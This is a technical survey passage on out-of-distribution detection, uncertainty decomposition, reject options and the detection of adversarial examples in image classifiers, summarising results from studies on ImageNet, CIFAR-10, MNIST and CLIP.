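Suppose a post office scans 10,000 characters, of which 1% are letters and the rest digits. A detector that catches 95% of the letters and raises a false alarm on 20% of the digits flags 95 letters and 1,980 digits. Of these 2,075 alarms, 4.6% are correct.

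This is a good detector by the standards of most benchmarks. If the scores for digits and letters follow bell curves of the same width, its AUROC is 0.96. The AUROC compares one random letter with one random digit, so it does not depend on how rare letters are. Many benchmarks also use equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If 5,000 of the 10,000 characters were letters, 83% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

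When outliers are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct alarms far more than catching the last few outliers does. Catching all 100 letters would raise that share only from 4.6% to 4.8%. If the post office raised the threshold until just 1% of digits triggered an alarm, the share would rise to about 36% under the bell-curve assumption, but the detector would catch only 56 letters. The 95th-percentile rule produces 495 false alarms, so even if it caught every letter, only 17% of its alarms would be correct.

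The absence of an alarm is much more informative, since only 5 of the 7,925 unflagged characters (0.06%) are letters. Whether 2,075 alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of each one. A clerk would check about 22 characters for every letter found, which may be tolerable. A car that braked unnecessarily for a fifth of ordinary scenes would be dangerous.

### Results on ImageNet

In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues used *probly* to compare more than 20 methods on ImageNet. The "near" test sets were SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from classes chosen to be easily confused with ImageNet's, and NINCO, whose creators inspected each of its 5,879 images to exclude ImageNet objects. The "far" test sets were iNaturalist (photographs of wild species) and Textures (images of surface patterns). The networks were ResNet-50s, a standard design, and each method used its own epistemic score.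 The researchers ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the near set.

These are average AUROCs over three runs:

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
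| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

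The deep ensemble beat the single network on far outliers, 0.820 to 0.779. On near outliers the ensemble led by only 0.006, and a single network with temperature scaling did slightly better than the ensemble. Temperature scaling also accounts for more than half of the ensemble's margin on far outliers. It adds no information about unfamiliar inputs, so part of the gap between methods comes from how their probabilities are scaled.

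The credal wrapper builds a credal set from the same ten networks as the ensemble and scores each input by the gap between the set's highest and lowest entropy. The improvement over the ensemble, 0.017 on near outliers and 0.008 on far ones, therefore comes entirely from measuring disagreement differently. Credal sets don't guarantee good detection, since one method that builds them around a single network to save computation reached only 0.678 on far outliers.

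The evidential models did worse than the single network on all four tests. The posterior network was barely better than chance on ImageNet, perhaps because the researchers' version compressed each image to 16 numbers before estimating densities for 1,000 classes. The natural posterior network, a later related model, scored 0.220 on far outliers for CIFAR-10, so it usually rated familiar images as more uncertain than unfamiliar ones. Reversing the score would give 0.780, but a developer with no outliers to test on wouldn't know to reverse it. This weakens the defence that evidential models only need to rank inputs correctly by uncertainty.

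Sharing most of the network among the ensemble members can also ruin outlier detection. An ensemble whose members differed only in the last layer scored 0.498 on far outliers for CIFAR-10, no better than chance, although it identified its own likely errors on familiar images well.

The averages also hide that "near" and "far" are poor guides to difficulty. The deep ensemble's AUROC was 0.849 on NINCO, a near set, compared with 0.825 on Textures and 0.815 on iNaturalist, both far sets. On SSB-hard, also a near set, it was 0.717.

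The choice of measure also mattered. Hofman and colleagues repeated the test with a score based on whether the members choose the same top class. This score is zero when they all agree, as they do for most familiar and unfamiliar images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of Monte Carlo dropout on house numbers fell from 0.898 to 0.633 with this measure.

Even the best result for far outliers on ImageNet, 0.828, would be of limited use when outliers are rare. Under the bell-curve assumption, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images would catch about 38% of outliers. In a set of 10,000 images with 1% outliers, it would flag about 38 outliers and 495 familiar images.

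### Uncertainty about the input itself

Aldomà and colleagues argue that the problem is using uncertainty about labels to detect unusual inputs. They trained ensembles of five simple networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers from SVHN. The house numbers tended to have high total uncertainty, but so did many CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty than the CIFAR-10 images.

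They then removed the most uncertain images step by step and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every house number as an error. Ranking by mutual information, the score the framework would recommend here, gave the worst results. Expected entropy and the maximum softmax probability both did better, although the framework treats them as signs of aleatoric uncertainty.

The result is probably due in large part to weak networks. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 68%, so they were uncertain about many familiar images too. Hofman and colleagues used the same pair of datasets with ten much more accurate networks, and mutual information separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.948. The experiment by Aldomà and colleagues shows that epistemic uncertainty can fail as an outlier score, but it doesn't show that this failure is inevitable.

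Their conceptual argument does not depend on this experiment. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both concern the label of a given input, and neither measures whether the input could plausibly have come from the training source. Aldomà and colleagues propose treating this as a third kind, domain uncertainty, which they express through the density *p(x | D)*, where D is the training data. Multiplying it by the predicted label probability gives the joint probability

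*p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) p(y | x, D)*.

If every ensemble member confidently classifies a capital O as a zero, the second factor is high. The detector can still reject the image if the first factor is low enough to make the product low.

When Aldomà and colleagues weighted the predictions by the true input density, the results improved substantially. No deployed system knows that density, so the improvement is an upper limit on what a density model could add. They also concede that a low joint probability doesn't show whether the cause is an unfamiliar input, a noisy label or high model uncertainty. Anyone choosing a remedy would still have to look at the factors separately. They cite a suggestion to use the density to filter inputs before running the classifier.

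Estimating the density is the hard part. Aldomà and colleagues cite several studies in which generative models, which learn the distribution of the inputs, gave unfamiliar images a higher density than images similar to the training data. One explanation is that the density depends heavily on low-level properties. Simple images with large smooth areas tend to get high values whatever they show. One remedy is to divide the density by that of a second, "background" model to try to cancel the effect of these properties.

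An input can have high density without being typical. In a standard normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 32 units away from it. A test point exactly at the centre would get a higher density than any training example, although no example looks like it.

Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional case in which a worse density model is a better outlier detector. Familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and outliers follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring values by the true density of the familiar ones gives an AUROC of 0.86, because −2 and 2 get the same score. A model that wrongly puts the centre of the familiar data far below 0 gives an AUROC of 0.92, because it assigns lower density to higher values across the range of the data. The second model is better only because the outliers happen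 to be centred above the familiar data, and nobody would have a reason to choose it without knowing that.

### Whether classifiers measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues go further and reject using ordinary classifiers as outlier detectors. Training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from an airplane. If an airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may confidently classify it as one of them. They conclude that these detectors measure whether the features look unusual or the label is unclear, when the task is to determine whether the input comes from another distribution.

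One test of feature-distance methods used a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, with dogs as the outliers. The network had never needed to separate cats from dogs, so their features largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar images and outliers, to estimate how well any detector could do with those features. It still made errors on difficult test sets, even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. This result doesn't set a strict limit, since a more flexible classifier might separate the features better. They also found that keeping only the directions in feature space that best revealed one set of outliers improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set often made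 detection worse on others, so even separable outliers are hard to catch when a developer doesn't know what outliers to expect and can't choose the right directions.

Scores based on class probabilities were poor at telling outliers apart from ImageNet images that show objects from several classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. These ImageNet images are familiar but have more than one reasonable label. Outlier images of striped textures, meanwhile, got the same uncertainty as familiar images. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images missed more than 60% of outliers on average.

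Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty can also fail to flag outliers, even though it is supposed to leave out ambiguity. With unlimited data from the training classes, an ideal learner would have no uncertainty left about its parameters, but inputs from other classes would still exist. To illustrate this, they fitted a Bayesian last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the layer's outlier detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

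This is a strong objection to treating epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliarity as the same thing, but a weaker guide to what happens in practice. Hofman and colleagues trained on about 1.3 million images and still found that ensembles detected far outliers better than a single network did. Epistemic uncertainty can be a useful warning of unfamiliar inputs without measuring unfamiliarity itself, although the modest AUROCs suggest that it will often miss them.

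Part of the objection applies to every kind of detector. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an input is an outlier depends on how outliers are distributed, which cannot be learned from familiar data. Li and colleagues accept that this is true of density models too. Every detector therefore relies on an assumption about what outliers look like. Detection with a classifier also requires that features useful for the training classes be useful for detecting new ones. Li and colleagues grant that extensive pretraining on many classes makes this second assumption more plausible.

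Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had already argued that a safety monitor should instead catch the classifier's errors, whatever distribution the input comes from. In one of their examples, brightening CIFAR-10 images step by step lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. There is no obvious point at which the images become OOD, but anyone with labels can check whether each prediction is wrong. A perfect OOD detector would reject many brightened images that the network classifies correctly and accept all ordinary images, including those the network misclassifies.

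This answers Li and colleagues well for shifted images with valid labels, because a monitor meant to catch errors should measure uncertainty about the label. It doesn't help with new classes. Every answer a cat-and-dog classifier gives about an airplane is wrong, so the monitor still has to recognise airplanes using the same inadequate features.

### A test set that contained a training class

The way a test is built can also make a detector's score misleading. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (July 2026) reported finding such a case while auditing a detector on scanned documents. The detector measured how a network's output changed when parts of the network were switched off. Its AUROC for near outliers was 0.326, far below chance.

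The supposed outliers were memos, and the network had been trained on memos. They were also among the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector, so it correctly rated them as familiar, but this lowered its score. Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the networks. The detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and that of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937 on the same test.

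The error leaves a recognisable pattern. A simple classifier trained on labelled memos and other documents separated the leaked memos perfectly, because the network had learned to distinguish them, while every detector without such labels did badly. Such a classifier usually cannot perfectly separate a class that is truly new but hard to detect. In controlled tests, a rule based on this difference flagged 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated settings and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 clean ones.

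Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The rule flagged only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, which he attributes to real similarity between the datasets. The fault therefore doesn't seem to explain the generally weak results on near outliers. After he removed the fault, classifiers trained with labelled outliers still reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 across 19 clean settings, and no detector without outlier labels closed the gap. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the features often contain the relevant information but the detector has no way to identify it.

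Balachandran cites a 2023 study that found ImageNet objects in older, widely used collections of supposed outliers, in some cases in more than half of the images. Correctly accepting those images would have lowered a detector's score. NINCO's images were checked by hand to avoid this problem.

### Combining both kinds of uncertainty

The designer of a system that can decline to answer has to choose which kinds of uncertainty should make it decline. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) separates ambiguity rejection, for inputs near the boundary between classes, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. It links ambiguity rejection to aleatoric uncertainty or an unsuitable type of model, and novelty rejection to a lack of data.

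*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) compares a rule that rejects inputs based on total uncertainty with one that uses only epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic rule accepts even a noisy input if the model's prediction is nearly as good as the best possible one. It would answer a question about a fair coin but decline to guess the meaning of an unknown Swahili word. This makes sense if the alternative is to ask an expert, who can't predict the coin either. If a wrong answer would have serious consequences, total uncertainty is the better guide, because an error caused by noise does as much harm as one caused by ignorance.

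Epistemic uncertainty isn't always the best guide to which data to collect. Hofman and colleagues tested which inputs a system should ask people to label. On one synthetic dataset, an ensemble that chose inputs by epistemic uncertainty averaged 78.3% accuracy as its training set grew, compared with 85.7% when it chose by total uncertainty. A single network trained on randomly chosen inputs reached 87.5%. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble did equally well with either kind of uncertainty. Collecting data in response to epistemic uncertainty is sound in principle, but how well it works depends on how good the estimate is.

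Many systems use the two estimates one after the other. They reject an input if its epistemic score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise report the classifier's probabilities. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz find three faults in this rule. It rejects an input just over the threshold even if the input is easy to classify. It makes every rejection with complete confidence, so the system can't report a 60% chance that an input is unfamiliar. The epistemic score may also be on a different scale from the logits, and the rule doesn't correct for this.

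Their alternative, unified uncertainty calibration, treats "unfamiliar" as one more class:

1. Collect held-out labelled images from the training distribution and compute their epistemic scores.
2. Relabel the 5% with the highest scores as "unfamiliar".
3. Fit a curve that converts the epistemic score into a logit for this extra class, choosing the curve that best predicts the new labels.
4. For each new input, apply the softmax to the original logits and the extra one together.

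Suppose two digits have the same epistemic score, which the curve converts to a logit of 3, and that only two classes matter. The first digit is clear, with class logits of 6 and 0. The softmax gives it a 95% chance of belonging to the first class and a 5% chance of being unfamiliar. The second digit is ambiguous, with class logits of 1 and 1, and gets a 79% chance of being unfamiliar. The threshold rule would have accepted or rejected both, because their epistemic scores are the same.

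Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz report that their method outperformed the threshold rule on a range of ImageNet benchmarks. It needs no outliers because it uses the oddest of the familiar images as its "unfamiliar" examples. Its probabilities are therefore calibrated for inputs of which 5% are odd in that way, not for the outliers it will receive in use.

Letting a confident classification offset a high epistemic score also risks accepting outliers. If the network reads a capital O as a zero with logits of 10 and 0, and the epistemic score adds a logit of 3, the image still gets a 99.9% chance of being a zero. The threshold rule would reject the O if its epistemic score was above the threshold, however confident the classifier was. The combined rule rejects it only if the curve turns that score into a logit of more than 10, and the developer fitted the curve without any letters.

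## Detecting adversarial examples by model disagreement

An attacker alters an image to make a classifier err, and can also choose an alteration that a detector will miss. A detector based on mutual information catches the altered image only if plausible models disagree about it. Whether to expect disagreement depends on why adversarial examples exist, and researchers have at least three explanations, which imply different answers.

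### The off-manifold hypothesis

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and almost every random setting of them looks like static. Real digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant and thickness, so they lie on or near a lower-dimensional surface, called a manifold, in the 784-dimensional space of possible images.

Earlier studies had used disagreement between models to detect adversarial examples. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) set out to explain why this seemed to work. They start from the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of natural images, where the training labels don't constrain a network's predictions.

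Suppose every training input has two coordinates and the second is always zero. Network A computes *x₁ + 5x₂* and network B computes *x₁ − 5x₂*, so they make identical predictions on the training data. If an attacker changes the second coordinate from 0 to 0.1, A's output rises by 0.5 and B's falls by 0.5. The average of the two outputs stays the same, but the alteration can be detected from the difference between them.

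Smith and Gal propose using disagreement between models as a substitute for distance from the manifold. Measuring that distance directly would be simpler in principle, but distance in pixels is a poor guide to how similar two images look, and models of image density are hard to scale.

### Two rival explanations

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, see nothing peculiar in adversarial examples. They start with a correctly classified image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Suppose the classifier gets a share μ of these noisy copies wrong. If its decision boundary is flat, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

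d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54 away from the original. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer, because random noise spreads over thousands of directions and only a small part of it points towards the boundary.

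Real networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet roughly followed the formula. On this account, an adversarial example is an ordinary error that lies near a correctly classified image. Models will disagree about it unless they make the same error.

The same paper uses a theorem that holds for a set of errors of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy copies (less than half) falls in the set, at least half of the copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of it. The set could be the images on which every member of an ensemble confidently makes the same mistake, so that disagreement does not reveal it. If one noisy copy in a thousand falls in this set, at least half of the copies are within 0.31 of it, again with σ = 0.1. An ensemble could therefore flag nearly all its errors on random noise and still leave undetected errors within an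 attacker's reach.

The other rival explanation is that networks learn real patterns that people don't use. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature *f* is useful if the average of *y f(x)* is positive, meaning that the feature correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both robust and non-robust features.

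Their main experiment has four steps:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a class at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat". To a person it is still a dog, so the label looks wrong.
4. Train a new network on a whole set of such images and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

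The new network classified the unaltered images well. The visible content of its training images had almost no relation to their labels, so it must have learned from the alterations. The alterations therefore contained patterns that also predict the class of natural images.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that separately trained networks are likely to learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why an alteration designed for one network often causes errors in another. If so, the members of an ensemble should tend to make the same error on an adversarial example, so mutual information, which measures their disagreement, should be low. The off-manifold hypothesis predicts that it should be high.

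The boundary between human and non-human features may be less sharp than this suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with patterns people recognise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer would give an adversarial image and did well above chance for most of the images.

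Each explanation could also be right for a different set of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, citing another researcher's adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features. Model disagreement might then detect only some attacks.

### Blended digits and gaps in the uncertainty

Smith and Gal first tested whether mutual information can be used to distinguish ambiguous images from unnatural ones. They blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. The first was to average the pixels, which lays one digit faintly over the other and looks like nothing in the training set. The second was to blend the digits' compressed versions from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. This gives a plausible digit halfway between the two.

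Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the path of plausible digits but peaked clearly along the path of averaged pixels. The same difference appeared in the halfway images of 3,000 random pairs. This is good evidence that mutual information can respond to unnatural images without responding to ambiguous ones, but the blends were not designed to fool a classifier.

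Next, they compressed each MNIST image to two numbers so they could map the classifier's uncertainty. For each point on the map, they reconstructed an image and measured the mutual information with Monte Carlo dropout. The estimates were reasonable near the training digits. Further away, the map had holes where the network confidently classified meaningless shapes, including one it labelled a 2.

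Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout sampling models from only one neighbourhood of the posterior. Combining several dropout networks trained from different starting points filled some of the holes. An attacker could still put an image in the remaining ones without causing disagreement.

They also explained why some earlier detectors worked with a cruder score, the variance of the softmax probabilities across passes. The mutual information is the sum over classes of

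average of *p* log *p* − *p̄* log *p̄*,

where *p* is one pass's probability for the class and *p̄* is the average over passes. Near *p* = 1, log *p* is approximately *p* − 1. Substituting this makes the linear terms cancel and leaves the average of *p²* minus *p̄²*, which is the variance. The softmax variance is therefore the leading term of the mutual information, up to a constant.

Summed variance approximates mutual information poorly when some probabilities are small. Suppose there are two classes, and two passes give the first class probabilities of 60% and 40%. The mutual information is 0.029 bits, and the variances of the two classes sum to 0.02. If the passes give 99% and 91%, the mutual information is almost the same, at 0.028 bits, but the summed variance is only 0.0032. Variance therefore gives less weight than mutual information does to disagreement between confident predictions,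 which attacks tend to produce.

### The cats-and-dogs test

For a more realistic test, Smith and Gal took a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained its final part to tell cats from dogs in photographs. They used dropout only in the retrained part, with 20 passes per image. The detector had to separate adversarial examples from a mixture of ordinary test photographs and ones with random noise. The table gives AUROCs for three attacks. An attack's strength limits how much it can change any one pixel.

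| Attack and strength | Entropy, single network | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method, 5 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Basic iterative method, 10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Momentum iterative method, 5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Momentum iterative method, 10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Fast gradient method, 5 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Fast gradient method, 10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

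An AUROC of 0.07 means an adversarial example had lower entropy than a random ordinary or noisy photograph about 93% of the time. Two things probably contributed. Many of the natural photographs were ambiguous to the network, so their entropy was high. An attack also raises the probability of the wrong class, which lowers the combined probability of the others, so a successful attack often produces a confident prediction with low entropy.

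Treating unusually *low* entropy as a sign of attack would have given an AUROC of 0.93, better than mutual information. But an attacker could evade that detector by crafting inputs that the model misclassifies with less confidence.

Mutual information can correctly score an attacked image above a natural one even when entropy ranks them the other way. Suppose every pass gives an ambiguous natural photograph an 80% chance of being a cat. Its entropy is 0.72 bits, but its mutual information is zero because the passes agree. Suppose two passes give an attacked photograph a 99% and a 91% chance of being a cat. The entropy of the averaged prediction is only 0.29 bits, but the mutual information is 0.028 bits, higher than the natural photograph's.

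Smith and Gal point out a limit to that advantage. Because expected entropy can't be negative, mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. If an attack on a two-class problem raises the average probability of the wrong class to 99.9%, the predictive entropy is 0.011 bits, and the mutual information can't be higher than that, however unnatural the image is. An attacker who makes the averaged prediction confident enough therefore keeps the epistemic estimate low without targeting it.

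When Smith and Gal counted only attacks that changed the label, mutual information detected the fast gradient method no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.49. All six attacks in their table changed the label more often with dropout than without it, although they concluded that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. For example, the basic iterative method at strength 5 succeeded 90% of the time with dropout and 76% without it.

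In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) checked the code behind the main result and found that it cropped the noisy photographs incorrectly, let information leak between images tested together and applied the softmax function twice. Because of these errors, the network accepted noisy photographs and rejected both clean and adversarial ones, which made detection look better than it was. With the errors fixed, detection was no better than random, and epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty. The bound on mutual information still holds, because it follows from arithmetic, but the AUROC of 0.73 is no longer evidence that disagreement detects attacks.

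Early dropout detectors in general failed once attackers designed their perturbations with the detector in view.

### The claim that Bayesian networks are inherently robust

Dropout only crudely approximates a Bayesian network, so a better approximation might succeed where dropout failed. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) made a stronger claim than Smith and Gal, arguing in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that under ideal conditions, a Bayesian network's averaged prediction resists a large class of attacks without a detector.

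These attacks use the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss changes with each pixel. The argument against them has three steps:

1. With unlimited data and a large enough network, training reaches zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. The loss is then flat along the manifold, so any gradient must point away from it.
2. For every such network, another one fits the data equally well but has the opposite gradient at the image under attack.
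3. If the prior doesn't favour either network, both get the same weight in the posterior. Their gradients cancel in the average, so the attacker has no direction to follow.

Networks A and B from the earlier example are each sensitive to the second coordinate, but their sensitivities cancel in the average. In this ideal case, the off-manifold hypothesis implies two protections, because the average stays correct while the disagreement grows.

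The theorem assumes unlimited data, an extremely large network, complete training, a smooth manifold, an uninformative prior and exact sampling from the posterior. Carbone and colleagues expected a similar effect in realistic conditions. They noted that training each ensemble member on a random resample of the data would not be enough, because the resulting variation lies along the manifold instead of away from it.

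A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), treats the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and proves a version of it. The proof uses the equivalence between infinitely wide Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes and assumes the manifold is flat. Real image manifolds are presumably curved, but the researchers argue that cancellation should still hold approximately if the manifold is nearly flat around each image.

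In a two-dimensional test where the data lay on a line, the average gradient pointing off the line was 0.013 for a Bayesian network with 512 hidden units and 0.123 for an ordinary network of the same size. The gradients cancel only when averaged over the posterior, so individual networks drawn from it can still be vulnerable. Bortolussi and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem covers only gradient-based attacks, and that even a tiny gradient can point in a direction useful to an attacker.

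Their experiments nevertheless looked promising. On MNIST, projected gradient descent failed to fool a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 86% of test images, compared with 33% for an ordinary network. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the figures were 64% and 41%. The Bayesian networks were less accurate on unaltered images, with 91% accuracy on MNIST compared with 98% for the ordinary network. Across more than 1,000 Bayesian networks, robustness tended to increase with accuracy among those sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

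### Three tests of Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the experimental evidence for its practical relevance. They examined the code behind the robustness claims and found that numerical errors had set many gradients to zero, so the attacks had failed for reasons unrelated to Bayesian averaging. Correcting the errors reduced the accuracy of the networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on attacked MNIST images from the reported 97% to 2%.

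They then ran their own three-part evaluation with four ways of approximating the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the most accurate of these, and Monte Carlo dropout is the crudest. The other two use variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. One fits it over the network's parameters, and the other over the functions the network can compute.

**Label prediction** tested whether the averaged prediction stays correct on altered images.

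**Detection** used equal numbers of clean and altered images. The system rejected the most uncertain images first, and the researchers averaged its accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the classifier gets every clean image right and every altered one wrong, a perfect detector scores about 85%, a random one 50%, and one that rejects all the clean images first about 15%. (Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5% for the two extremes, because they treat the accuracy curves as straight lines.)

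The shift detection test used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, such as digits and clothing. The altered version changed only the unfamiliar images, to try to lower the model's uncertainty about them.

These are the results for networks trained on MNIST, in per cent:

| Test | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Monte Carlo dropout | Variational, parameters | Variational, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
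| Label accuracy, clean images | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Label accuracy, altered images | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Detection score | 60.2 | 27.3 | 20.3 | 17.5 |
| Shift detection score, unaltered | 83.9 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| Shift detection score, altered | 47.2 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 15.5 |

An ordinary network's accuracy on altered images was 1.1%, so the Bayesian networks were no better at predicting labels. Bortolussi and colleagues had used smaller alterations, but Feng and colleagues also found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks when the alterations were smaller.

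The detection scores in the table come from an attack aimed at both accuracy and uncertainty. An attack aimed only at accuracy was enough to bring the scores of three of the four methods below 40%. Like the argument about entropy, this suggests that a successful attack often gives altered images lower uncertainty than clean ones as a side effect.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a partial exception. Its detection score of 60% on MNIST is better than chance, which fits the idea that a more faithful posterior gives more useful disagreement. But it scored only 41% on Fashion-MNIST and is too slow for large networks. On CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues could test only the other three methods, all three scored about 20%.

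The shift result also affects ordinary outlier detection. Before the alteration, every method separated digits from clothing almost perfectly. Afterwards, function-space variational inference scored close to the worst possible, rating nearly all the clothing as more familiar than the digits. A detector that works well on naturally unfamiliar images may therefore give no protection against someone who wants an unfamiliar image to be accepted.

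These tests rejected images by total uncertainty, so they don't measure how well mutual information would have done. Feng and colleagues justify the choice by saying they found no advantage in epistemic uncertainty, as in the corrected cats-and-dogs test. Mutual information also can't exceed total uncertainty, so when an attack brings total uncertainty close to zero, mutual information must be close to zero too.

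### Lower uncertainty in CLIP

Most of this evidence comes from small networks. CLIP is a much larger model trained on pairs of images and captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Lu, Tao and colleagues tested CLIP against three attacks on 16 datasets, from photographs of pets to satellite images. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range.

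All three attacks lowered accuracy and predictive entropy on most datasets. Average accuracy fell from 64% to a few per cent. The model thus usually made more confident predictions on the altered images than on the originals, although it misclassified nearly all of the altered ones.

Lu and colleagues split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts by reinterpreting CLIP's outputs as the counts of a Dirichlet distribution, as in an evidential model. They report that the attacks could distort both estimates. This finding is less secure, because they had to use a different scaling constant for each estimate. With CLIP's own constant, the epistemic estimate fell almost to zero for every image. The drop in total uncertainty doesn't depend on the choice of constant.

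### Which kind of uncertainty adversarial examples belong to

Aleatoric uncertainty explains at most a small part of the problem. Zhang and Evans (2021) used the roughly 50 human judgements per image in CIFAR-10H to score how doubtful each label is, in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*. The score is one minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the largest share who chose any other single label. It is 0 if everyone chose the official label and 2 if everyone chose the same other label.

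The label uncertainty score averaged below 0.1 across all CIFAR-10 test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 across the images misclassified by networks trained to resist attacks. These networks are therefore more likely to misclassify ambiguous images. But when Zhang and Evans let one of them decline to classify the 2% of images with the most uncertain labels, its accuracy under attack rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%. Most of the remaining errors under attack were on images that people label consistently.

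An alteration too small for a person to notice doesn't make a clear image ambiguous. If nearly everyone reads an altered 3 as a 3, the true probability of that label is still close to one, and the aleatoric uncertainty is close to zero. A classifier that labels it an 8 has estimated that probability incorrectly. Because epistemic uncertainty is defined as uncertainty about *p(y | x)*, the cause of the error is epistemic.

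More data usually reduces epistemic uncertainty, but if Ilyas and colleagues are right, more natural images won't remove the error here, because the non-robust features do predict the labels of natural images. Training on correctly labeled altered images, in which those features are unreliable, can reduce it. The uncertainty is therefore reducible, but only with data that ordinary collection doesn't supply.

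This classification by cause is of little help in predicting the estimates. Mutual information is high for the altered 3 if the models extrapolate differently, as expected under the off-manifold hypothesis. It is close to zero if they have learned the same non-robust features, or if the attacker has made their average prediction confident enough. The reliable experiments mostly found low uncertainty for adversarial examples, so a low epistemic estimate is not evidence that an image is unaltered.

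## Keeping uncertainty estimates reliable under adversarial perturbation

Some adversarial perturbations change a classifier's reported uncertainty without changing its predicted label. This is enough to defeat selective prediction, because the system decides whether to answer by comparing that uncertainty with a threshold.

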